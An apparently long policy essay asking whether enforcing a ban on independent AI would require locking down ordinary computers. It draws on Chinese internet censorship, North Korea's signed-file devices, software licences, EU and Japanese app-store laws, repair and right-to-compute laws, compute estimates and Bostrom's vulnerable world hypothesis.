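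For years the Chinese authorities concentrated on VPN suppliers. Apple began removing VPN apps from its Chinese store in July 2017, and told two US senators that it had removed 674 that year. In December 2017, a court in Guangxi sentenced Wu Xiangyang to five and a half years in prison for selling VPN access. Users had little to fear in 2015, according to the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019).

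That tolerance has shrunk, at least on campuses. China Digital Times' *【立此存照】“使用即违法* (2026), a timeline whose title includes "using it is illegal", lists warnings and equipment purchases from September 2026 onward. One finance school told students not to install a proxy even if they couldn't find the academic papers they needed. A vocational college in Yiwu awarded a 170,000-yuan contract for a system that would match foreign browsing to individual accounts and recognize at least 200 proxy services. A health agency in Suzhou wanted a device that could detect common VPN protocols.

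The timeline relies on posts by a single X account. Some come from anonymous contributors, though many describe public notices and tenders. In one anonymous case, a student in Zhejiang said they were summoned by their school for visiting "sensitive" foreign sites, despite having only used the ordinary campus network to look up an English exam and apply for visas.

### Green Dam

China once tried to put a filter on every new PC. On May 19, 2009, the industry ministry ordered manufacturers to include Green Dam, the supposed pornography filter, with all computers sold after July 1. Nearly 40 million computers had been sold in China the year before. The ministry didn't post the order on its website until June 9, according to *Chinese Government Requires Censorship Software To Accompany Computers Sold After July 1* (2009), by the CECC, a US commission that monitors human rights in China. Owners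 didn't have to use the program, and the government had paid for only one year of free use.

*Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System* (Wolchok, Yao and Halderman, 2009) describes two serious security flaws in the filter, both found in less than 12 hours. One let any website that a user visited take control of the computer, and the other could let someone install malicious software through an update to the filter's lists. Some of those lists came from CyberSitter, an American filter, and the Chinese programmers had apparently also copied a 2004 CyberSitter news bulletin by accident. The programmers soon patched the first flaw, but Wolchok and colleagues found another way for a website to take over the computer in just over an hour. If the plan had gone ahead, millions of PCs would have shared the same weakness.

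In polls on four Chinese web portals, more than four in five respondents said they would remove the program or not use it. The state-run *China Daily* questioned who would decide what to block, and two Chinese law professors objected in a letter to the State Council that parents could install a filter on the computers children used. The US commerce secretary and trade representative called the order a barrier to trade, and 19 foreign and international trade associations asked the ministry to reconsider.

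According to CECC's *Chinese Government Delays Pre-Installation of Censorship Software on Computers Sold in China*, the ministry postponed the requirement the day before the deadline, saying that companies needed more time. On August 13 the minister, Li Yizhong, said that consumers could choose whether to install Green Dam, which would remain compulsory only in schools, internet cafes and other public places. Internet News' *Another Nail in the Coffin for Green Dam?* reported that a Beijing school had removed the software from most of its computers because it conflicted with administrative software.

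Computer companies doubted that the retreat would last. *Cablegate* (2009), a cable from the U.S. Embassy in Beijing, reports that a Dell manager told American diplomats the policy might return within six months. But the ministry never restored the general order, so Green Dam is a counterexample to the idea that a state always tightens its controls over computers.

Green Dam is a limited precedent, because the Chinese government could abandon it and still block websites with the Great Firewall. A government trying to stop people from running AI models would have no such alternative, because a model works without an internet connection once someone has downloaded it.

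### Free access that half the students ignored

Some internet users get around the Great Firewall, and the Chinese government tolerates this to some extent. Chen and Yang (2018) observe in *The Impact of Media Censorship* that the government can disrupt VPNs much more thoroughly than it usually does, and that it does so during the annual session of parliament. They suggest that it holds back at other times because foreign businesses rely on VPNs. Their experiment helps explain why the firewall can still work even though people can get around it.

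In November 2015, researchers recruited 1,807 students at two Beijing universities and set aside 331 who already had ways around the firewall. They randomly chose about two-thirds of the rest to receive 18 months of free access to a tool for bypassing it, which normally cost $25 a month. Only 53% activated the tool, despite six rounds of reminders. Inattention to the messages doesn't explain the low rate, since 86% of students who won a free video-streaming account in the same way activated it within a week. Among students who actively used the tool without further encouragement, fewer than 5% regularly read foreign news sites.

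Some students also received four months of encouragement. For the first two months, newsletters introduced them to blocked news outlets, but this had little effect on their reading. For the next two, Chen and Yang paid them $2.50 for each correct answer in four quizzes based on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. Students in this group were 15 percentage points more likely to activate the tool, and those who did began reading the newspaper for an average of 5.6 minutes a week. They kept up most of this reading for more than a year after the payments stopped. About 23% of the newly exposed students later paid to keep their access.

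So demand was low partly because students underestimated what they were missing. The results might be different now that universities are threatening students who use VPNs.

Active users who received no encouragement spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, but not on the news. Google's services took up more of that time than any other site. AI developers would be crossing the firewall for useful tools, so they probably resemble these students more than newspaper readers.

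### Censorship as friction

The political scientist Margaret Roberts calls this kind of control *friction*, which makes information slower or more expensive to get without making it unavailable. Most people then settle for something easier, and many never realize that a censor is involved. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Roberts (2017) distinguishes friction from *fear*, the threat of punishment, and from *flooding*, the burying of unwanted news under other material.

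Surveys that Roberts cites found that only 3% to 5% of urban residents used a VPN. People who knew about VPNs but didn't use them mostly said they had no reason to, didn't know how, or couldn't be bothered, and few mentioned fear. The users were younger, richer and better educated, and more of them worked for foreign companies. Roberts calls the firewall a "regressive tax" because it blocks the people with the least money and technical skill.

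The leaks may even help the government. According to a summary of Roberts's book *Censored*, the firewall separates a small, skeptical elite from the wider public it would need for political influence. The elite can read what it likes, but few other people hear about it. Chen and Yang found that information spread modestly between roommates. If one student followed foreign news and knew about a censored event, the other was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too.

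Friction-based censorship works badly when the government suddenly takes away something popular. Roberts and a co-author believe that people downloaded millions of VPNs after China blocked Instagram in September 2014. Many wanted entertainment but soon began visiting banned political sites, according to Stanford FSI's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*. A sudden ban on chatbots that people use every day could have a similar effect.

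### Friction against AI developers

A censor can ignore the few people who get past it, but a ban on independent AI may have to stop them. Suppose *N* people could build or run a forbidden model, and each has a probability *p* of going ahead despite the friction. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is:

(1 − *p*)^*N*

The table sets *p* first at an optimistic 1%, then at 22%, the share of students at the more elite university in Chen and Yang's experiment who already had ways around the firewall. The comparison is only illustrative, because getting past the firewall is much easier than training a model.

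| People able to do it | Chance that nobody does, if *p* is 1% | Chance that nobody does, if *p* is 22% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 8% |
| 100 | 37% | Almost zero |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | Almost zero |

Friction could therefore help against frontier training while only a handful of organizations can attempt it. It would do little once thousands of people had enough hardware, which is when, according to the escalation argument, a government would turn to stronger measures.

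A firewall hinders downloading a model less than it hinders reading foreign news regularly, because a developer has to get past it only once. A traveler could also carry the model across the border on a portable drive. China blocked Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, in 2023, yet Chinese companies have continued to publish their models there. This is weak evidence about a real ban, because the government wants those companies to succeed and Chinese developers can use domestic sites instead.

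Software controls that hinder unauthorized AI without preventing it are better suited to protecting a monopoly than to halting AI development. A company that sells AI needs app stores, payment services and many users, and a government can interfere with all of these. If the approved chatbots are good, most people won't look for forbidden ones, much as Chinese users settle for domestic websites. Outsiders could still train and run models, but they would struggle to build a business that competed with the monopoly.

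### North Korea's signed files

North Korea doesn't leave the choice of software to its users. The state's Korea Computer Center built a desktop operating system, Red Star, from Linux and made it look like Apple's Mac software. Security researchers Florian Grunow and Niklaus Schiess examined Red Star in a 2015 talk, *Lifting the Fog on Red Star OS*. Grunow estimates that version 3.0 dates from about June 2013.

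Hackaday's *32C3 Inside Glorious Leader's Operating System* (2015) reported that Red Star checks its own files against a stored list of signatures when it starts, and restarts the computer if someone has altered a file. It also adds a hidden mark to documents, based on the serial number of the computer's disk. According to SecurityWeek, it can mark files on a USB drive before the user opens them. An investigator who finds a banned document could use the marks to trace the computers it had passed through, much as the KGB used its samples of type to trace leaflets.

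Red Star is less restrictive than some reports claimed, because it comes with a tool that gives the owner full administrative control. Grunow also warns that the researchers had never been to North Korea and worked from leaked copies, which they believed were genuine.

Tablets are much more tightly locked. The Ullim has been on sale since at least 2014 and is a Chinese tablet with the wireless hardware removed, according to 38 North's *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (2017). The researchers explained how it works in Insinuator's *Woolim* (2016). When the owner opens a file, the tablet looks for one of two digital signatures:

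- **NATISIGN** shows that the government approved the file.
- **SELFSIGN** shows that this particular tablet created it.

To make a SELFSIGN signature, the tablet calculates the file's hash and signs it, then attaches an encrypted block containing its own identification numbers. If the owner copies a photo to a friend's tablet, it won't open, because the friend's tablet didn't create it. A file with no valid signature won't open on any of these tablets. Apps must have the government's signature and be on a list of permitted programs. Another program takes a screenshot whenever the owner opens an app, and the owner can view the screenshots but can't delete them.

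Such a tablet would block independent AI very effectively. It would reject model weights from abroad and any program for running them. The researchers found no major bugs and thought an ordinary user had almost no chance of getting past the controls, though they did not disclose a few possible weak points.

North Korea could extend these controls to devices it had already sold. 38 North cites a study that found a compulsory update brought the signature system to all Android devices in late 2013. Williams and Schiess later studied the system on North Korean phones in *Project Reveal*.

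By outside estimates, North Korea has 6 or 7 million mobile phone subscriptions for about 26 million people. Nobody outside the country knows how many tablets it has sold or how many owners have broken the locks. The researchers also couldn't observe the tablet on the country's internal network, which is separate from the internet.

South Korea's central bank estimates that income per person in the North is about a thirtieth of the South's. Locked devices can't explain much of that gap, because North Korea was poor long before it had tablets, and central planning and international sanctions also hurt its economy. But the locks would make it hard for a student or a small company to write and share software.

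China controls app stores and networks, but its citizens can still buy a PC, write any program they like for it and work in one of the world's largest AI industries, even if they need a VPN to read some of the research. China has never tried to stop its people from developing AI, so its experience isn't evidence that such controls would be enough to do so. North Korea's locked tablets are closer to what a strict ban would need, but even North Korea must leave some machines unlocked for the engineers who write the tablets' software.

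## Laws and licences that keep devices open

In many countries, some laws and software licences make it easier for owners to choose or change the software on their devices. A government that wanted to lock down every computer would have to repeal these rules, override them or find an exception in them.

### Free software on locked devices

*Free software* is software that anyone may run, study, change and share. Much of it, including Linux, is released under the GNU General Public License (GPL). The developer keeps the copyright but lets everyone copy and modify the program on certain conditions. According to the preamble to the *GNU General Public License (GPL3)*, anyone who distributes the program, even for money, must pass on the same freedoms and make available the *source code*, the form of a program that programmers read and edit.

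Source code is much less useful if the device won't run a changed version. In the early 2000s TiVo sold a video recorder that ran Linux, and the company published the source code. But the recorder checked a digital signature when it started, so it wouldn't run software that its owner had altered.

Version 3 of the license, from 2007, closed this gap for consumer devices. The *GNU General Public License (GPL3)* requires a company that sells a "User Product" containing version 3 software to also supply "Installation Information", meaning any methods or keys the owner needs to install and run a modified version. The device must not stop working merely because the owner changed the software.

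A User Product is, roughly, anything people normally use at home. It still counts if businesses use it heavily, unless business is its only significant use. A gaming PC would qualify, but a rack of H100s would not. The rule doesn't apply if nobody, including the maker, can change the device's software. The preamble to the *GNU General Public License* allows for later versions to extend the rule to other products.

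Linux stayed on version 2. Its creator, Linus Torvalds, thought the license should make companies share their changes to the code but shouldn't tell them how to design their hardware. Other leading Linux developers published similar objections in 2006. Switching would also have been very difficult, because thousands of people own the copyright in parts of Linux and many had contributed under version 2 only. On the usual reading of version 2, a phone maker can put Linux in a locked phone as long as it publishes the source code. Android phones run on Linux, so its license does little to keep them open.

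Companies can also avoid version 3 of the GPL by using other software. For more than a decade, Apple shipped Macs with an old release of Bash, a program for typing commands, that predated Bash's move to that licence. In 2019 it switched the default to a program with a more permissive licence.

### Europe's rules for app stores

The European Union (2022) put a duty to allow outside software into law with its Digital Markets Act (DMA). The act applies to "gatekeepers", large platform companies that the European Commission designates. Four of its rules affect how open a device is:

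- Article 6(4) makes gatekeepers let people install apps and app stores from outside the gatekeeper's own store.
- Article 6(7) gives other companies free access to the same hardware and software features that the gatekeeper's own services use.
- Article 5(4) lets developers tell customers about offers elsewhere and sell to them there.
- Article 5(7) stops gatekeepers from requiring developers to use their *browser engine*, the software that runs the code in web pages.

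Apple had the most to change because its App Store had been the only source of ordinary iPhone apps. In January 2024 it announced that it would allow other stores in the EU, but it introduced a fee of €0.50 for each first installation of an app in a year, after the first million. The developer of an app with a total of 3 million first installations in a year could owe €1 million even if the app earned very little.

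Apple also made people go through several steps and warnings to install another app store. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), Epic Games reported that 65% of people who tried to install Epic's store gave up. After Apple simplified the process in July 2025, the figure fell to 25%. Epic is a longtime opponent of Apple, but its figures suggest that a company can permit outside software and still deter most of the people who want it.

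In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how developers could direct customers to other offers. It also reached a preliminary finding that Apple's terms for outside app stores broke the law. Apple appealed the fine. In August 2026, Apple (2026) announced new terms, which took effect on October 1. They replace the installation fee with a 5% commission on digital sales in apps from outside the App Store, so developers owe nothing for apps that make no sales. They also let more organizations, including nonprofits and universities, run a store or distribute apps from a website.

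Apple said its disagreements with the Commission over these terms were resolved. The Commission welcomed the changes and promised to monitor how Apple carried them out, according to Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026).

Every app must still go through *Notarization*, in which Apple checks that it works and poses no serious threat. In October 2025, the human rights group ARTICLE 19 argued in its *Complaint against Apple Digital Markets Act* (2025) that Apple's restrictions are neither strictly necessary nor proportionate. Tsai (2026), in *New EU App Store Terms to Comply With DMA*, suspected that the EU had been tricked or had surrendered, and quoted a reader who thought developers should be able to reach iPhone owners without any contract with Apple. Notarization is the law's main weakness as a safeguard against an AI ban, because a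 government could pressure Apple to block AI apps from all the app stores Europeans can use.

The rule on browser engines has had less effect so far. In November 2026, Mozilla, Shopify and others urged the Commission to enforce it against Apple (Levytam 2026, *Coalition Urges EU Action on Apple's iOS Browser Rules*). Browser engines matter to an AI ban because they determine how fast a web page can run a model.

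The EU is also using the DMA to open phones to more AI, which is nearly the opposite of what a ban on independent AI would require. In January 2026 the Commission began proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services the same access to Android features that its own Gemini has.

### Japan's smartphone law

Japan passed a similar law in June 2024. It prohibits designated companies, such as Apple and Google, from blocking or hindering other app stores on their mobile systems, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Japanese Regulator Balances Cybersecurity, Competition Concerns in MSCA Implementation Guidelines*. The guidelines, which took effect on December 18, 2025, also require the companies to allow outside payment systems and file annual compliance reports, as PocketGamer.biz's *Japan orders Apple and Google to open payment systems* explains.

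In practice, Japan's law has opened the iPhone less than Europe's has. In August 2026, Apple still let developers distribute apps directly from websites only in the EU, so a Japanese developer whose app no store would accept had no equivalent way to reach iPhone users.

### The case against open phones

Apple argues that a website has no store operator behind it, so a criminal could use one to distribute harmful apps for a long time before anyone noticed. A policy brief from ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues more broadly that different operating systems need different rules. It recommends letting phone companies block links to unchecked sites and exempting them from EU penalties when they restrict something to meet an imminent, well-documented threat. Năsulea and Năsulea (2026), in *The DMA Compliance Trap*, argue that giving outside AI services access to Android's deepest features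 conflicts with the EU's own cybersecurity law.

The most striking number on this side is Google's comparison of malware from the internet and from its own store, but people who install apps from websites may also take more risks in other ways. The figure also doesn't show how much harm would follow if a law opened a closed phone. Europe's experience can't settle this either, because Apple still checks every iPhone app there. Macs are a useful comparison because their owners can run unchecked programs after clicking through warnings. Hundreds of millions of people also use PCs that are at least as open.

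Officials have found some security arguments less persuasive. The US Federal Trade Commission was unconvinced by many of manufacturers' reasons for restricting repairs, according to Faegre Drinker's *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026). In 2026, citing safety, Cisco and IBM backed a bill to exempt critical infrastructure from Colorado's repair law, but it failed after press coverage (Techdirt, *Tech Companies Fail To Kill Colorado’s ‘Right To Repair’ Law*, 2026).

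Even if the fraud argument is right, it supports only a lock that careful owners can turn off, such as Android's, which has a one-day wait. An AI ban would need a lock that even careful owners can't turn off.

### Repair laws

Manufacturers can use software to stop people from repairing their own devices. In *parts pairing*, the device checks a component's identity and doesn't work properly with a replacement that the maker hasn't approved. For example, a screen from an identical phone may fit but lose some of its functions.

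In August 2026, Techdirt's *‘Right To Repair’ State Laws Continue To Surge, But Enforcement Remains Nonexistent* counted eight US states with repair laws: Massachusetts, New York, Texas, Minnesota, Colorado, California, Oregon and Washington. Consumer Reports' *Do You Have the Right to Repair?* also lists eight, but includes Connecticut instead of Massachusetts, whose best-known repair law covers cars. Faegre Drinker counts 13 states with a repair law of any kind.

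Right-to-repair laws generally make manufacturers supply parts, tools, manuals and repair software to owners and independent shops, but they differ widely on software locks. For equipment made or used in the state after January 1, 2026, Colorado forbids manufacturers from using parts pairing to disable a working replacement, reduce a device's performance or display misleading warnings. The law exempts fingerprint readers and similar components, according to Crowell & Moring's *Right to Repair*. The Tech Care Association's *Right to Repair in 2026* (2026) reports that Texas lets manufacturers require remote authorization or an internet connection before a part works.

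Enforcement of right-to-repair laws has been weak. Techdirt's Karl Bode had yet to see a state enforce any part of them, although some were four or five years old. In Texas, Connecticut and Kansas, only the state attorney general can enforce the law, while Colorado may allow private lawsuits. In a survey that Consumer Reports cites, 71% of people in the states that then had such laws were unsure whether they had a right to repair.

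Repair laws do little to help people install different software. A state can require Apple to sell replacement batteries without requiring it to let owners replace the operating system.

### The federal ban on breaking digital locks

Owners who try to remove a software lock themselves may break a federal law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. It prohibits bypassing locks that control access to copyrighted works, including the software in a phone or tractor, and selling tools for doing so. Doctorow criticized this law, among others, in his 2011 talk.

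Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from the US ban on breaking digital locks, on the advice of the Copyright Office. Since 2010, exemptions have let people remove the limits on which apps their phones can run. But an exemption usually covers only the person who breaks the lock, so someone who sells the necessary tool may still violate the law.

The Copyright Office plans to recommend renewing the exemption for repairing consumer devices, according to the Tech Care Association. Comments on new proposals are due December 7, 2026. The Repair Association's *Right to Repair Legislation* notes that state repair laws and federal rules on digital locks address separate barriers. A shop might get the manual under state law but still be barred by federal law from bypassing the lock.

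### Montana's right to compute

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) is the only law here that protects owning hardware as well as using it. It covers "computational resources", which include hardware, software, algorithms, cryptography and machine learning. Government restrictions on people's ability to own or use these for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The interest must be of the highest order, and the government must have no less restrictive way to achieve it.

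The act lists a few compelling interests, such as preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and stopping nuisances from data centers, but allows for others. An early version would have required a way to shut down AI systems that control critical infrastructure, but legislators replaced this with a requirement for a risk management policy.

Zhukova (2025), in *Montana Just Guaranteed a Right to Compute*, criticizes the act for vague rules and a lack of penalties. The phrase "lawful purposes" is a particular problem, because a state that made unlicensed AI training a crime could argue that it was no longer a lawful purpose. A court might reject this argument, since accepting it would make the protection nearly worthless.

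Other states have done less. Arizona passed a law in 2025 that only stops local governments from restricting computing at a person's home, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. New Hampshire's House passed a broader bill in March 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study in May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). The Ohio House of Representatives' *Ohio Right to Compute Act* passed committee but has not had a vote in the full House.

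NetChoice's *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026), testimony from a technology industry group, presents right-to-compute laws as extending free expression and privacy to digital tools. Critics see the laws partly as protection for companies. Gizmodo's *Right to Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US* links them to the rush to build data centers. The advocacy group LSSC tracked five bills in four states, most of them based on a conservative organization's model bill, and warned that most would make it very hard for local governments to restrict AI (LSSC's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI*).

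### When a government cites security

None of these rules would reliably stop a government that insisted on locking down devices for national security. The table shows the main ways around them and who would decide whether to use each one.

| Law or license | Main way around it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| GPL version 3 | Makers use other software | The maker; courts if a copyright holder sues |
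| DMA, Article 6(4) | Measures to protect the device or its operating system | The Commission, after the company justifies them |
| DMA, Article 10 | Exemption for public health or public security | The Commission |
| Japan's smartphone law | Measures for security, privacy, child protection and similar aims | Japan's Fair Trade Commission |
| State repair laws | New exemptions, or a federal law | State legislatures or Congress |
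| Digital-lock exemptions | The exemption expires | The Librarian of Congress |
| Montana's act | A compelling interest and narrow limits, or a federal law | Courts or Congress |

Version 3 of the GPL makes no exception for government orders. If a company can't obey both an order and the licence, it may not distribute the program at all. A lockdown law would therefore push version 3 software out of consumer devices.

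A company would have trouble using Article 6(4) to block AI programs, because a model that helps someone make a weapon doesn't endanger the phone it runs on. Article 10 fits better. The Commission can grant an exemption on its own initiative, and in an emergency it can suspend a duty before it finishes its assessment. It must review each exemption at least once a year. But an exemption only allows a company to close its devices, and the EU would need another law to require it.

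To pass Japan's test, a company must have one of the listed aims and no option that restricts competition less (Slaughter and May's *Japan starts public consultation on draft rules*). Like Article 6(4), the test governs what companies may do and doesn't prevent parliament from passing a lockdown law.

In Montana, preventing a catastrophe would almost certainly count as a compelling interest, so the dispute would be over whether the state had a less restrictive option. The draft treaty's limit on large clusters might pass this test while a lock on every laptop failed it. But if the escalation argument is correct and a ban couldn't work without a general lockdown, the state could cite it to show that the lockdown was necessary.

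The act binds only state and local government, and it expressly doesn't override federal law. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal ban would prevail over it anyway. The Supreme Court has held that Congress can't order state officers to carry out a federal program, so Montana could refuse to have its police search for computers. Its refusal would matter little if federal agents had to inspect only a few hundred data centers, but much more if they had to inspect home computers.

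### Free software choice without free access to chips

A right to install any program does little for an AI developer who can't get the hardware. The DMA could help someone put an AI app on an iPhone, but it doesn't give anyone a right to buy an H100 or to run one without a licence from its maker. Japan's law and the repair laws don't either. Montana's act protects ownership, but it can't override federal export controls or a treaty that Congress puts into effect.

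A ban covering only large clusters of data-center chips would therefore hardly conflict with most of these laws, but a ban on running models at home would conflict with several, because it would have to control which programs people install. The right to choose software matters most for home use, since someone who has a copy of the weights and a gaming PC needs no other hardware.

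## Must the ban extend to all computers?

Critics and many supporters of a ban on independent AI expect that ordinary computers will eventually be able to train or run dangerous models if chips and methods keep improving. They disagree about whether anyone could stop that improvement, and whether the power to stop it would be more dangerous than the AI.

### Uranium and AI chips

Supporters of a ban often compare AI chips with uranium, which governments already track. Large amounts of uranium have two main uses, making bombs and generating electricity, so inspectors can watch enrichment plants and reactors and ignore everyone who uses the electricity. One critic, who advised the US government on its chip export controls, argues that the comparison fails because a chip is itself a general-purpose tool. To learn whether a chip is training a forbidden model, an inspector has to find out what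 its user is doing, and most users are doing something harmless. The critic spent months looking for a mechanism that would block only the dangerous uses and preserve everyone else's privacy, and concluded there probably isn't one.

Power sensors on data-center GPUs can detect training without reading anyone's data, but they can't show whether the training is permitted.

Some defenders reply that the comparison with nuclear weapons is about relations between states. A government that built forbidden AI would risk sanctions or war, as one that builds nuclear weapons does. That may be right, but it doesn't settle how much each government would have to monitor its own citizens.

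The comparison with nuclear weapons also gets weaker over time. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and physics limits how far anyone can reduce that amount. Nobody knows of a similar limit for AI anywhere near today's compute requirements. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023), who is not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*, points out that a human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 12 watts. From an estimate of how much computing the brain does, he infers that 10²⁴ FLOP should eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. That is the draft treaty's upper limit for a training run, and that much compute cost about $1 million in 2023.

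### Who would run the controls

The former adviser's more serious objection is that whoever controlled the world's supply of compute would hold great power and could use it to make their own rule permanent. The adviser thinks this is especially dangerous while many democracies are weakening, and that a permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction. The adviser still supports some export limits and some rules that make sellers check who their customers are.

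Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse parts of their treaty, such as concentrating chips in a few places and tracking researchers. But they think the alternative is worse, because without a halt they expect a private company to build superintelligence, leaving between one and ten people in control of it with little public oversight. To limit abuse, they suggest sharing control among several governments, defining officials' powers narrowly and making their work transparent.

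This argument is less convincing to someone who doubts that superintelligence is close, because they would have to accept a definite increase in state power now to avoid an uncertain one later. The safeguards also protect states better than they protect citizens. A council of American and Chinese officials, or a chip that needs signatures from several governments, could stop one state from using the controls against another, but neither would do much for a citizen whose government used its list of AI researchers to harass opponents.

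Other critics worry about a ban that doesn't cover the whole world. Developers could rent chips in a country outside the ban without moving there, and the least cautious researchers would be the most likely to do this. Governments that had joined the ban might then be tempted to attack data centers in countries that hadn't. Scher and colleagues agree that partial bans would achieve little. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a US-Chinese agreement without worldwide enforcement would gain only a couple of years.

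These critics also note that many proposals for a pause would not restrict chip research. If chips' performance per dollar doubled every two and a half years, it would be 16 times higher after ten years, and developers could use all of that improvement as soon as the pause ended. The draft treaty mostly avoids this problem by also restricting chip research.

### How long small machines could stay exempt

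*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The book's website accepts that its proposed policy would make it illegal for a person to own more than about eight unmonitored H100 chips, and that something would be lost. But it argues that a limit set too low would hamper only a few people, since nine H100s cost at least $270,000, while one set too high could kill everyone.

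The site also says that AI won't always need enormous computing power. Even if nobody could train new language models, people could study the existing ones, learn something about how intelligence works and invent more efficient algorithms that evade the monitoring. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to ban research too.

More optimistic defenders say a government could stop chips and algorithms from improving well before laptops became dangerous. They think it could use the decades gained to develop *verified* hardware, which would refuse to run dangerous programs without revealing what else the owner did. Under one proposal, AI chips costing more than about $1,000 would run only signed code. Its supporters consider this a small burden, since iPhones and game consoles already work that way.

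Opponents answer that people who buy an iPhone today can also buy an open PC. The rule would leave cheaper machines alone, but it would take away that choice for the most powerful home computers, because an RTX 5090 costs well over $1,000. Supporters of the rule therefore concede a good part of the escalation argument, since they consider a lock on fast consumer hardware tolerable. Aarne and Petrie, who would exempt consumer chips, mention a small tax on chips that can run any program or that have fast links as a gentler option. The tax would steer most buyers toward console-like devices without forbidding the others.

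Estimates of how much time there is vary widely. In one exchange, a defender put it at more than 100 years, and someone else answered that 10 to 15 was more likely. A rough calculation shows how both figures could be reasonable. Suppose a gaming card trains a third as fast as an H100 that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s of useful work. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take it:

10²⁶ / (3.3 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 9,600 years

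For one card to finish within a year, chips and methods together would have to improve 9,600-fold.

| What keeps improving | Years until one gaming card could do the job in a year |
|---|---|
| Methods threefold a year and chips 49% a year | 6 |
| Methods threefold a year, chips not at all | 8 |
| Chips 49% a year, methods not at all | 23 |
| Methods 10% a year, chips not at all | 96 |

The shorter times are probably too short. They don't account for the card's limited memory, and they rest on the assumption that better methods help one card as much as they help a data center, which Gundlach and colleagues' experiments give reason to doubt. No one knows whether 10²⁶ FLOP is the right figure for a dangerous model, either. Still, the table shows that small machines could stay exempt for a century only if the ban almost stopped progress in both chips and methods.

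### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known general version of the problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Governments couldn't have kept the method secret for long or removed all the glass and metal from the world. Even if very few people wanted to destroy a city, there would have been enough of them to destroy hundreds.

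The hypothesis is that some level of technology will almost certainly devastate civilization unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

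Bostrom considers four ways to make such a world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, much more effective policing, and much stronger global governance. He thinks the first two have limited promise. If individuals could cause the disaster, the state would need *preventive policing*, which means watching people closely enough to stop anyone who starts preparing to cause it.

Whether preventive policing could work depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether the police can distinguish them from innocent activity. Frontier AI training is fairly easy to police on the first two counts, since it takes months and uses megawatts of power. A future training run on a gaming PC might also take months, but nobody outside the house would notice it, and it would look much like any other heavy use of the graphics card.

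To show how far policing might have to go, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software analyzes the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. If the system cost $140 per person each year, covering everyone would take less than 1% of the world's economic output. The police wouldn't need to break encryption, because they could see what people typed and what was on their screens.

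A government with such a system could enforce a ban on AI without locking any computers, even once ordinary devices are powerful enough to develop it. The escalation argument therefore doesn't show that a general lockdown is necessary, though few people who object to locked computers would prefer to wear a camera.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether more surveillance would be good overall, and he doesn't say that governments should build the Panopticon. He warns that despots could use it to protect themselves from rebellion. One safeguard he suggests is requiring several independent parties to approve its use. His main practical worry is that a surveillance system would take many years to build, whereas a dangerous discovery might give only days or hours of warning. Building it in advance and leaving it switched off would reduce the delay, but would also create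 what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

The danger also depends on how many people have access to a technology. If one person in a million would use it destructively, the technical staff of the top AI companies probably include no such person, while a billion computer owners would include about 1,000. The share of people who would cause a disaster with AI could be much higher, because a developer who wrongly believes that a model is safe can cause one without wanting to.

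### Objections to Bostrom

The economist Robin Hanson, in a 2018 blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that individuals are becoming more destructive. He had yet to see data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs or hacking. He quotes a researcher who found that, per dollar, nuclear weapons are about as lethal as an AK-47 rifle. This is a fair challenge to the general hypothesis, but it is weaker against the worry about AI. There are good data on the falling cost of a given AI capability, though they don't measure how much harm the capability would do.

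Hanson also criticizes Bostrom for saying almost nothing about the drawbacks of stronger government. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, arguing that a state with total surveillance would use it for its own purposes and might not prevent the disaster. For example, most countries keep farm subsidies that governments have long known are wasteful, because a small, politically active group benefits. The essay argues instead for defenses that people can use themselves, such as vaccines and protective equipment. Commenters replied that Bostrom's example assumes such defenses have failed, and that unusually strong surveillance might be needed only temporarily.

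Surveillance might even create more of the people it is meant to stop. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, describes a vicious circle in which growing surveillance leads to totalitarian rule, which radicalizes more people and so seems to justify more surveillance. He would rather identify dangerous technologies in advance and reduce the number of people who want to use them. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, another forum essay, adds that few people want to cause a global catastrophe.

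Bostrom had already argued that reducing the number of destructive people would help only a little. Nobody knows how many it would take to devastate civilization with some future technology, and the answer could plausibly lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Halving their number reduces it by only 0.3 orders of magnitude, so if the uncertainty spans three to six orders of magnitude, the risk would fall by about 5% to 10%.

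### If ordinary devices become powerful enough

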